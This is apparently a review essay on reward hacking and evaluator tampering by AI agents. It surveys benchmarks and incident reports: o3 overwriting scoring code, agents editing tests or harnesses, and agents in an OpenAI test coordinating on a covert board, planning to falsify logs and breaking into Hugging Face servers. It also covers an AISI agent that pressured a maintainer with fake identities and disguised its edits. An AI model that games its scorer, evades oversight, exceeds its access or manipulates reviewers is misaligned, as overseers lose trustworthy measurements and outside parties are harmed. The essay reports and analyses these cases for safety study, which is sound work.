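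The last experiment simulated a news service in which showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic and affected whether they came back. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed the readers faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way changed readers more at the same level of accuracy. Context swapping didn't help in this experiment.

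These were tiny systems in environments designed to include the incentive, and none of them submitted a plan for approval. They are only close analogues of a planner that influences the verdict on its plan. But they are strong evidence on the narrower question of whether such a planner needs goals of its own, because a one-layer network has no model of its readers it could use to scheme.

### Feedback while a model is running

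The agents in those experiments changed through training, but language models can show a similar effect with fixed weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one model edited an essay, and a second model rated each draft and suggested improvements. The first model then revised the essay to earn a higher rating. Over successive rounds, the ratings rose while the quality, as people judged it, stayed the same or fell.

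The judge's comments entered the editor's context, the text it works from, and this was enough to steer later drafts towards whatever the judge overrated, even though nobody had trained the editor to exploit the judge. How severe this was depended on the model's size and on how much context the editor and judge shared.

In this experiment the editor changed only the essay, so it exploited a flawed evaluator without altering it. The distinction is less clear when the judge also reads the earlier drafts and comments, because what the editor wrote in round one may affect the judge in round five. An agent that publishes its outputs can also change the world between rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes agents whose posts become more toxic as they seek engagement on social media. A planner that tested messages on committee members and kept refining whichever got the warmest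 replies would be in the same kind of loop, and it would have changed its reviewers before it delivered its plan.

Newer models still have this problem. *COBALT* (2026) gave models programming tasks with some incorrect test cases. The models could revise their code in response to the results but couldn't edit the tests. Even the latest models often followed the faulty feedback and departed from the intended behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which returns to an older set of small test worlds, attributes the failure to the model's initial competence. A capable model quickly finds a strategy that earns reward and settles on it before discovering the safe one. This explanation doesn't require the model to have a preference about the world either.

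### Telling a preference from a selection effect

Suppose the venue planner places holds on the university more and more often as training continues. Training that selects for favourable verdicts would produce this behaviour anyway, so it is no evidence that the planner cares where the conference takes place. The same is true if the planner learns which committee member to ask first, or waits several steps for a benefit. Even hiding the holds from the committee is weak evidence, because plans that get caught score worse and so are selected less often.

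Finding a new method is more informative. If the developer blocks the booking tool and the planner immediately phones the university instead, a fixed habit doesn't explain the call well. The planner is probably working out how to reach some result, though that result may be only a high score.

To tell whether a planner is pursuing a high score or a particular outcome, someone has to make the two conflict. The developer could change the scoring so that recommending the university earns more than recommending the riverside hall, and let the planner learn this. A planner that seeks a high score should switch to the university. If it instead finds new ways to steer the committee to the hall, even though this lowers its score, it behaves as though it prefers the hall. The evidence for such a preference is stronger if the planner does the same in other tasks with different scoring, or keeps working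 for the hall after the verdict is final and nothing more can affect its score.

Removing the reward alone is a weaker test, because behavior learned from a reward can persist after the reward is gone. Retraining under context swapping would help rule this out, since each planner's interference would then benefit only the next planner's score. But the simulated recommender, which had no preferences about news, still changed its readers under context swapping.

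## How often do AI agents change their scoring environment before submitting?

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models' abilities, reported that several recent models had tried to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* takes most of its examples from o3, a reasoning model made by OpenAI. In one run, o3 replaced the function that scored its programs with one that gave full marks to anything. In another, where it had to write a fast numerical routine, it disabled part of the timing and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed.

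Replacing the judging function and disabling the timing changed the scoring environment, but taking the stored answer did not, because the scoring program's calculation stayed the same. Agents in programming tests also often use special-casing, writing code that recognises particular test inputs and returns the expected outputs. All of these are reward hacking, but only changes to the scoring environment are evaluator tampering. Many studies report a single rate for all reward hacking.

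METR's figures are pooled in this way. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, or about 30% of runs, and on one of those tasks o3 hacked in every run. METR suggests that much of the gap exists because o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to get round and may have given the model the idea. Differences in task difficulty and in the harness may also have contributed.

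The true rates are probably higher than the reported ones, because both detection methods can miss hacks. The researchers inspected suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench and had another model read the records on HCAST. When they tried both methods on one set of runs by an older model, they found five hacks. Inspecting high scores caught three of them, and the model reading the records caught four.

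o3 had nothing to gain from any of this, since METR's scores played no part in its training. METR takes the behaviour as a sign of what earlier training had rewarded, which fits the argument that selection on verdicts can produce interference without any further goal. Ignorance of what the user wanted doesn't explain it well. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its hacking plans matched the user's intention, it answered no every time.

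### Two small models that edited their evaluator

Atinafu and Cohen designed their benchmark to count changes to the scorer separately from leaks. Each episode starts with a fresh folder containing a training script, an evaluation script and data. The agent proposes edits to these files to improve a machine-learning model's score. The three tasks are predicting credit risk from tables of figures, classifying small photographs, and deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. After applying the edits, the benchmark trains the model and records two scores, one from the folder's evaluation script and one from reference code.

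Every task ran at four levels of protection:

| Protection | Can an edit change the reported score? | Can training read the test data? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Locked evaluator | No | Yes |
| Blocked test data | Yes | No |
| Both | No | No |

When the evaluator is locked, the benchmark computes the score from clean copies outside the agent's folder. Without the lock, the files an agent may edit include the reference code, so the benchmark also checks whether the evaluation script has changed.

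Atinafu and Cohen first ran scripted attacks with two language models, using 120 episodes per model at each level. With only the evaluator locked or only the test data blocked, the attacks succeeded every time through the route left open. They never succeeded when both protections were on.

Two agents then worked without a script, from the same default prompt, which told them to improve the metric and did not tell them to tamper with anything. Across 240 episodes per level for each model, the agents tried to alter the evaluator about half the time. The benchmark logged no attempt to read the test data, though its logging can miss reads by programs that the agent's code launches. About half of all episodes ended with a corrupted score when the evaluator was editable, and none did when it was locked.

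That zero follows from the design, because the lock forces the reported score to equal the trusted one. An edit to the evaluation script can't succeed, however often agents try. Locking the evaluator raised the measured median running time per episode by about 25 to 31%, because these agents triggered many extra evaluations and checks. For a control agent that edited nothing, full protection added only about 2%.

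The 50% figure pools the two agents, so it may mostly reflect which agents Atinafu and Cohen chose to include. If one agent tried to alter the evaluator in every episode and the other never did, the pooled rate would be 50% whichever language model the agents used. Atinafu and Cohen report 0.5 for both of their models, even though one is about six times the size of the other. They don't publish a rate for each agent, so this explanation is only an inference. If it is right, adding a third agent that never or always tried to alter the evaluator could have moved the figure to 33% or 67%.

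The result is also limited because the models tested, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a Qwen model (7 billion), are far weaker than those companies now use as agents. Any edit to the evaluation script counts as an attempt, even if a confused model changed the wrong file. Confusion can't explain every attempt, since the corrupted scores tended to be well above the trusted ones. But the experiment is best read as a demonstration that agents told to raise a number will sometimes edit the script that reports it, not as an estimate of how often a leading model would.

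### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Some agents improve by modifying their own harness. In each iteration, the agent proposes changes, the system runs and scores the changed version, and successful versions become starting points for later ones. The search ends with one selected agent, so changing how versions get their scores during the search can affect which agent is selected.

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao audited the published records of four self-improving agent systems. ADAS keeps an archive of agent designs and writes new ones, AFlow searches for better workflows, DGM keeps a pool of programming agents that modify themselves, and HyperAgents also lets agents rewrite the procedure that improves them. The audit also covered ScientistOne, an automated research system that doesn't evolve its harness but does edit its workspace and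 settings. GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, read the changes from each iteration and listed any tampering it found.

Wang, Zhang and Shao tested how reliable Luna is by planting pairs of edits in real recorded changes. Both edits in a pair went in the same place, but one broke a rule and the other did a similar job harmlessly. Luna found 74.9% of the rule-breaking edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

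An error rate of 6.3% sounds small, but one iteration can contain many edits. If ten harmless edits each have that chance of a false alarm, independently of one another, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ = 0.48.

The last column below reverses this calculation to give the number of harmless edits per iteration at which false alarms alone would produce the reported rate.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Harmless edits needed |
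|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 29 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 20 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 15 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 3 |

False alarms on three harmless edits per iteration would be enough to account for AFlow's rate, and on five for ScientistOne's. Real changes often involve many edits across several files, so the two lowest rates could be mostly false alarms. Ordinary edits may set off fewer false alarms than the planted harmless edits did, though, because each planted edit imitated a tampering edit in the same spot.

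Random false alarms explain the ADAS findings less well. They would have to average about 1.8 per iteration for 84.6% of iterations to have at least one. Luna reported only 1.12 findings per iteration, so the findings are spread too evenly for chance. Either the agents in ADAS did something questionable in most iterations, or Luna repeatedly flagged the same harmless feature. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so some rates could be too low.

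A larger difficulty is that the audit's definition of harness tampering covers much more than changing the scorer. An agent also tampers if it exceeds its permissions, attributes a result to the wrong version or leaves out a required component. In HyperAgents, 59% of findings concerned evaluation, so the scorer was probably the main target. In ADAS, which has the highest tampering rate, the largest group of findings (42%) concerned how a version runs. This breakdown is rough, because Luna identified the right part of the harness for only 40.2% of the planted tampering edits, with missed edits counted as wrong.

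A finding also doesn't imply intent. The auditor compares the code before and after a change, and the label doesn't depend on what the model was trying to do or on whether the change helped. The US standards agency NIST takes a similar view of cheating on AI evaluations, because a solution the evaluators didn't intend spoils the measurement whatever the model's intent. This rule is sensible for deciding whether to believe a score, but it can't establish whether the agent was scheming.

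It also matters whether the change affected the verdict. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, judges this separately from whether a run is flagged. A flag means that someone should look at the run, and the score becomes untrustworthy only if the flagged behaviour changed the final verdict. Undoing each flagged change in the five systems and rescoring would show how many changes affected the verdict. Some probably did not, just as an edit to the venue committee's spreadsheet might leave the ranking of the halls unchanged.

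The audit's evidence that these changes survive selection is more worrying than the rates at which they occur. The final selected agents carried an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM, against 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. In the two longer-running systems, some of these dated from the first ten iterations of runs that lasted 80 to 100. A long line of descent collects more changes of every kind, including harmless ones that Luna wrongly flagged, so survival doesn't prove that tampering helped these agents win. But it suggests that selection doesn't reliably remove bad changes, and a reviewer who examined only the last iteration's edits would miss one made 90 iterations earlier.

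### Weak points in the scorers

How often agents alter a scorer depends partly on how many scorers they can reach. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, found several vulnerable scorers while adapting benchmarks from earlier research. Their system resembles a planner more closely than most because a programming agent decides how to search for a better program, runs its own experiments, and submits candidates to a server that scores them.

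On four tasks, a candidate could control its own score, because its code ran inside the process that computed the score or could run there when the process loaded its output. One signal-processing candidate tampered with the evaluator this way and obtained a score of 200 million, while the exact right answer to that task earns 0.727. A score that high would attract attention, but a candidate with the same access could have given itself 0.75, which would be harder to notice.

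The agent exploited the other weaknesses without changing the scorer. Some evaluators didn't check that an output was a real solution. On a table-rearranging task, a program that discarded the table and returned one constant row many times scored 0.994, while the best legitimate program scored 0.737. On a load-balancing task, the agent couldn't read the scoring data from its own workspace, but its submitted programs ran where they could, and those that read it raised the score from 0.25 to 0.44. The agent also used early submissions to retrieve hidden data that later submissions relied on.

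In that last case, the agent acted during the search to get a better final verdict, using each submission partly as a probe. But in the terms used for performative prediction, it was learning rather than steering, because it found out what the scorer would test without changing how the scorer worked.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues list weaknesses in the evaluators but don't report how often agents exploited them. They say their agent discovered the leaks, but for the scoring takeovers they report only what a candidate could obtain. They fixed the evaluators by running candidates separately and passing only the proposed solution to the scorer.

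### What leading models do

In the newest measurements, leading models cheat fairly often on some tasks but rarely alter the scorer. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on programming tasks whose tests no correct program can pass, so every pass is a cheat. Some tasks had one wrong expected answer, and others had tests that contradicted each other. The agents could edit the test file.

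| Model | Passed with one wrong answer | Passed with contradictory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Overall, Sonnet cheated in 21.7% of its runs, Opus in 2.8% and Haiku in 1.7%. All 46 cheats were special cases in the agent's own program. None left an edited test or any sign of tampering with the harness.

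The contradictory tests are better evidence of how often agents change their scorer, because a single special case can't satisfy them but editing the test file would have worked. No agent passed that way in 240 runs, though a true rate of about 1% could still produce that result by luck. Some agents also cheated without failing repeatedly first. In a larger set of 55 cheats, which includes runs where Ghosh had told the model to expect monitoring, 16 had the special case in the first version of the program, before any test had run.

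*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) reports much the same pattern in an earlier generation of commercial assistants, which were given difficult programming problems with editable tests. On 145 well-posed problems, OpenAI's Codex special-cased in 0.7% and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2.1%, and neither modified the tests. Google's Gemini CLI modified the test program once, but its solution would have passed without the edit, so the case doesn't meet the third condition for influencing a verdict. Gemini also deleted test files on 3.4% of the problems, always after solving them. Gabor and colleagues attribute the deletions to training that taught it to tidy up, and they count them separately from reward hacking.

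Nine other problems had faulty tests, such as tests that accepted only one of several correct answers. On these, special-casing rose to between 22 and 44%, but the models still never changed the tests. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the pattern is consistent with Ghosh's results. When honest work can't pass, these models tend to tailor their answer to the scorer rather than change the scorer.

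*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found more tampering. It gives agents longer multi-step tasks, such as analysing logs or speeding up a program, and every task has an honest solution. Across thirteen models, none newer than Claude Opus 4.5, exploit rates ranged from 0 to 13.9% of runs and averaged 6.5%. Tampering made up 19% of the exploits, or roughly 1.2% of all runs. This estimate is slightly high because a run with several kinds of exploit counts as tampering if any of them is tampering, and because writing to any protected file counts too.

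The rate depends on the model and the task. For o3, tampering was the leading category, and the overall exploit rate was 11.8%. Tasks about speeding up a program produced the highest rates for most models. In one typical example, a model reasoned that it could improve the reported speedup more easily by changing how the benchmark ran than by rewriting the algorithm. METR saw o3 interfere with timing, and the auditors of the 118-million-token server in *InferenceBench* also saw interference with timing. Agents may tamper with the measurement when they are scored on speed because a special case, which can often satisfy a pass-or-fail test, won't satisfy a timed one. This explanation is a guess from a handful of cases.

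Difficulty matters as well. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. Claude Opus 4.5 went from no exploits to 1.2%, and o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%. A model that leaves the scorer alone on an easy benchmark may therefore behave differently in a long search with no honest solution in sight. (Tightening the environment cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%.)

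For some leading models, there is no usable rate. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness, but gave no percentage. Its examples involve extracting hidden tests and hidden source code, not altering the scorer. The cheating was frequent enough to make the main result, the model's time horizon, almost meaningless. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR estimated Sol's at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success.

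*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more. The programming-tool company Cursor saw more hacking in stronger models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The impossible tests showed the same pattern, except among Claude models, while a third group saw less hacking in stronger models. Cursor's auditing model judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on one benchmark retrieved a known solution, which is a leak. The OpenAI models that broke into the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently seeking a leak too. Neither result measures how often these models change a scorer.

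The evidence that training matters is better. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained mainly on examples used exploits in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for the one trained by reinforcement learning, though the models also differ in other ways. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) makes similar comparisons in four pairs of models and reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Most of its tests involve getting a high score without tampering with the scorer, such as by logging an invalid sale to reach a quota.

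In one of their settings, which is harder to classify, a customer-service agent must send every customer a link for rating the conversation. The test measures whether the agent withholds the link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones. Doing so changes which ratings enter the average, without altering the rating form or the calculation. This is evaluator tampering under the definition used here because it changes the evaluator's inputs, but a search for edited files would not detect it.

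Rates also depend heavily on what the agent is told. METR ran o3 on one task twenty times with each of several instructions. According to the table that Rogero reproduces, it planned a hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat." Instructions affected Sonnet 5.5 far more. On 60 impossible tasks, Ghosh reduced its cheats from 22 to 8 by adding that an AI reviewer would read the record, and to 1 by telling it not to special-case the tests. When asked for a final report to the user, the models admitted the special case for all 55 cheats, but Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it during the work in none of their 52.

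## Has this happened outside a test environment?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. They did so before submitting their answers, and most seem to have been looking for information about the program that would score those answers.

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI published its own account the same day, 26 August.

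### Impossible tasks and a shared message board

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must use that vulnerability to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, that proves it got in. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited as intended.

On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some of them for several days. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents could install software from a shared repository. Late on 8 July, one agent used the repository to leave a message asking the others for ideas. It had concluded that its task was impossible, because the program discards the output of the faulty code. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By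 the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the reason. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. These agents were like the planner in the supplier example that can't reach the pass mark honestly. Such an agent has little to lose by interfering, because it expects to fail anyway.

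### The check the agents imagined

The agents worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, which gave them the right answer to any task without hacking anything. This took them less than four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the full report. They could have cheated by submitting these flags and received full marks.

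They held back because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which describes a second check, on whether an agent used the intended vulnerability. They concluded that a model would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in another way. OpenAI had not included this check in its version of the benchmark. Agents that had already seen a computed flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find it in their records, and they sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flags.

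Hundreds of agents therefore set out to defeat a check that did not exist. One of them, which had inherited its notes from the agent that started the board, handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to hack and tried to replace the originals with them. Others tried to find out how the scorer worked or to interfere with it. Agents also worked on falsifying records of their own actions. METR believes these projects account for most of the board's activity between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack on Hugging Face.

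An agent working alone can learn little about a scorer that runs only after the agent has submitted and shut down. But the board let an agent that was nearly out of budget arrange for information about the scorer to reach the others after it submitted. One attempt revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Some agents recruited volunteers for this and other risky experiments, and one reluctant volunteer heard from another agent that the volunteer was poisoned and so had no score to lose.

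### The attack on Hugging Face

On 9 July, the agent that started the board noticed that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar benchmark. The next day, an agent found and posted working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose files, and by that afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in, and about 700 agents took part in all.

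To find out why, METR had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
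| Resetting the program they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Sol chose one main reason for each agent. For about 60% of the agents, that reason was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30% it was to get solutions or records of other runs.

OpenAI instead says that looking up solutions online was a main cause of the incident. The disagreement matters because finding a solution is a leak, while studying the scorer to fool it is preparation for tampering. METR's explanation seems better supported, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. OpenAI also reports that most agents had the correct flag, and that many kept working on the attack for days afterwards because they were thinking about the imagined check. But the two motives overlap, since a record of another agent's run could contain a solution, clues about the scoring, or both.

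The agent that had handed out so many assignments had the more direct aim of swapping in the agents' easier versions of the programs they had to hack. This would be possible if Hugging Face's systems also supplied those programs, but the agents it sent to check found no such connection.

Many of the agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another agent proposed politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but dropped the idea when a second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access). METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

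At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all those METR identified as main organisers of the attack. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, so they probably never submitted anything. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI did not link its own agents to the break-in until 20 July.

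### How good is the evidence?

The sequence of events is well established. Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently, and OpenAI later found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. METR could also match almost all of a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them.

On its first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which covered about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR estimates that these capture a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The transcripts include the agents' unedited reasoning. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It couldn't query the internal research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and what it removed included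 some context about how that model was trained. The agreed scope didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

The evidence about motives is weaker because METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, as many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran on Sol. METR caught Sol making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled METR. METR also did not have time to check the labels in the table closely.

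The records are not entirely reliable either. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless METR received different logs.

### How closely does the attack fit?

The attack matches the failure studied here in timing and purpose. The agents acted on outside systems before submitting their answers, to affect how a scorer would judge those answers. As in Bostrom's thought experiment, a review of the answers would have come too late to prevent the harm, in this case to Hugging Face.

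But the attack meets only the first of the three conditions for influencing a verdict. Hugging Face had no part in the scoring, so nothing the agents changed there could raise a score. They came closer to changing the scoring environment inside OpenAI, where they got a modified program into the store that supplied software to the tests, but OpenAI found no evidence that any run loaded it. OpenAI calls the whole effort "a failed metagame", meaning that the agents reasoned about how to satisfy the grader and gained nothing by it.

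In the terms used for performative prediction, most of the attack was an attempt to learn about the scorer so the agents could steer it later. Like XII with its closed directory, the agents had to change things to get information, but they did so on servers that belonged to someone else.

The agents' mistake about the scorer also matters for predicting this kind of behaviour. In a causal influence diagram of OpenAI's actual test, no arrow runs from the record of a run to the score, but the agents acted as though one did. Someone who knew exactly how OpenAI computed the score could have drawn this diagram, concluded that the agents had no reason to interfere, and wrongly predicted that they wouldn't.

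At first, the agents behaved much like those in controlled experiments, since computing a flag is similar to special-casing a test. They turned to the scorer when they decided that a correct flag would not be enough. That belief can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude models that Ghosh gave contradictory tests had no legitimate way to pass and still didn't do so by editing the tests. OpenAI's agents also had much larger budgets and hundreds of collaborators, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent.

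In other ways the incident is a poor guide to planners at work. The task was hacking, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block it, so breaking into one more computer was close to the assigned work. It would be a larger departure for a planner that is moving a database. OpenAI later found that attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym could become over a hundred times rarer with the instructions and harness it uses in ChatGPT. The output also differed from a plan, because a flag is either right or wrong and nobody has to approve it or carry it out.

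The volunteers fit the definition least well, because they gave up their own chance of a good verdict to improve other agents' chances. A poisoned agent thought it had little to lose, but some volunteers still had large budgets and hesitated before agreeing. A planner that cared only about its own score would have no reason to volunteer.

### What OpenAI found in its training

OpenAI attributes much of this behaviour to training. It had trained the research model to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes the model generalised from this to improvised channels. This training may explain the volunteers better than any calculation about their scores.

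Training also rewarded interference directly. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent gained control of the machine and changed the time, and training rewarded this too. Both cases meet the minimal conditions for interference without any further goal. OpenAI reviewed the model's reasoning and found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the model.

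Staff had seen some of the signs. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. After agents overloaded the repository on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had built another. OpenAI was not running its monitors of models' reasoning on these tests. It has since tightened its containment and extended the monitoring.

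### Pressure on a human reviewer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered another case on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

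In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. A maintainer had to approve any changes to the project. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

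This case comes closer than the Hugging Face attack to a planner influencing a reviewer. The agent had submitted a proposal that a maintainer had to approve, and it tried to win approval by means other than the proposal's merits. But the maintainer was judging an intermediate step, not the agent's final result. AISI says the agent was trying to solve the challenge and does not report any attempt to influence how the challenge was scored.

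As at OpenAI, the behaviour was partly due to the challenge seeming impossible. In some runs, errors in the instructions led agents to believe that it had no permitted solution. In other runs, an agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that the people it was dealing with were real. If it thought they were part of the simulation, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat a reviewer it knew to be real.

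### Traces that later runs can find

One of AISI's agents left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. At OpenAI, agents running a different model recovered material that the Hugging Face attackers had left in the shared repository and used it to regain administrator access on 19 July. In both cases, an agent's actions during one run changed the conditions of another. Early and late runs may therefore not be comparable, even if no agent has altered the scorer.

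Tests that use the live web can also go wrong because answers are already online. The BrowseComp benchmark has agents search the web for hard-to-find facts. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered its published scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after better detection found more unintended solutions. The best single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73% when Anthropic marked three such answers wrong. For a team of agents, Anthropic found 11 cases, blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The team still answered eight correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. These corrections were for leaked answers, not for changes the agents made to the scoring environment.

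## Can a planner influence the people or models who judge its plan?

During AISI's tests, an agent used fake identities to press a software maintainer, who refused to approve its code. Most contact between a planner and its reviewers is friendlier. The planner asks a question, shares a draft or passes on something it has found, and the reviewer welcomes the help. An auditor can find the changed file when an agent alters scoring software, but may find nothing wrong when a reviewer has changed their mind, because the reviewer usually thinks of the new opinion as their own.

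### Contact before the plan arrives

Contact can change what a reviewer believes about the options, such as what each venue costs. It can also change the standard the reviewer applies, such as how much a pleasant setting should count against a higher price. No experiment seems to have separated the effects of the ordinary kinds of contact, so we have to reason about them from examples.

A planner choosing a conference venue might ask the committee how much more it would pay for a hall on the river. The planner would learn something it couldn't look up, but the question implies that a riverside location is worth paying for. A committee that had never considered this criterion would now have a price for it on record. Asking "What matters most to you?" would not suggest a criterion, though the answer might be too vague to use.

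Interim drafts let a reviewer catch mistakes while they are easy to fix, such as a hall with no step-free entrance. A reviewer who has commented on three drafts has also put work into the plan, and may find it awkward to reject. The comments also show the planner which arguments persuade the reviewer, much as the judge's comments did in Pan and colleagues' essay-editing loop. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong imagines an extreme version in which a system keeps changing its list of plans as it predicts people's reactions to the list, until the only stable list contains a single plan too seductive to refuse. He adds that this may not happen.

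The planner has to choose what to include in a briefing, because nobody on the committee wants to read forty reviews of two venues. If it forwards only five, and all five complain about the university's catering, the committee may conclude that catering is the main difference between the venues and give it more weight. The effect could be stronger if the planner sends the reviews only to the member who cares most about food, since nobody else can then put them in context.

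The order of the options can matter too. A planner might present a hotel at £90,000 before the riverside hall at £60,000. The hotel is a real option, and the committee may want to know about it. But seeing it first could make the hall look cheap to people who had expected to pay £45,000, the university's price.

Pressure can also be informative. If the hall will release the date on Friday, the committee needs to know, even though the deadline forces a decision before the treasurer returns from holiday. But if the hall offered to hold the date for two weeks and the planner asked for two days, the planner created the deadline during the search, even though it is now real.

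If contact with the planner changes only a reviewer's beliefs, someone can check those beliefs against the facts. A change in the reviewer's standard is harder to assess, because whether the final plan is better depends on which standard is used, the old or the new.

### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study AI systems that can change the preferences by which people judge them. They write θ for a person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects the person's judgement, such as beliefs and emotions. R_θ is the reward the person would assign in that state. The system's total reward over H steps is the sum, over steps t, of

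R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

where s is the state of the world and a is the system's action. Someone has to decide which θ to use. Using θ₀ throughout judges everything by the person's preferences before any influence, θ_H uses their preferences at the end, and θ_t uses whatever they prefer at each moment.

These choices can lead to opposite behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI shows him some, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first showing is worth −100 to him and each later one +100.

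- By his preferences before the influence, the AI should never show him any.
- By his preferences afterwards, it should start at once, even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob approves.
- By his preferences at each moment, it should start if there are at least three steps, because the later gains outweigh the first loss.

Bob's initial preferences seem the right ones to use, but only because he began as a sceptic. If he had begun as a believer, the same standard would require the AI to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to convert him again if he lost interest.

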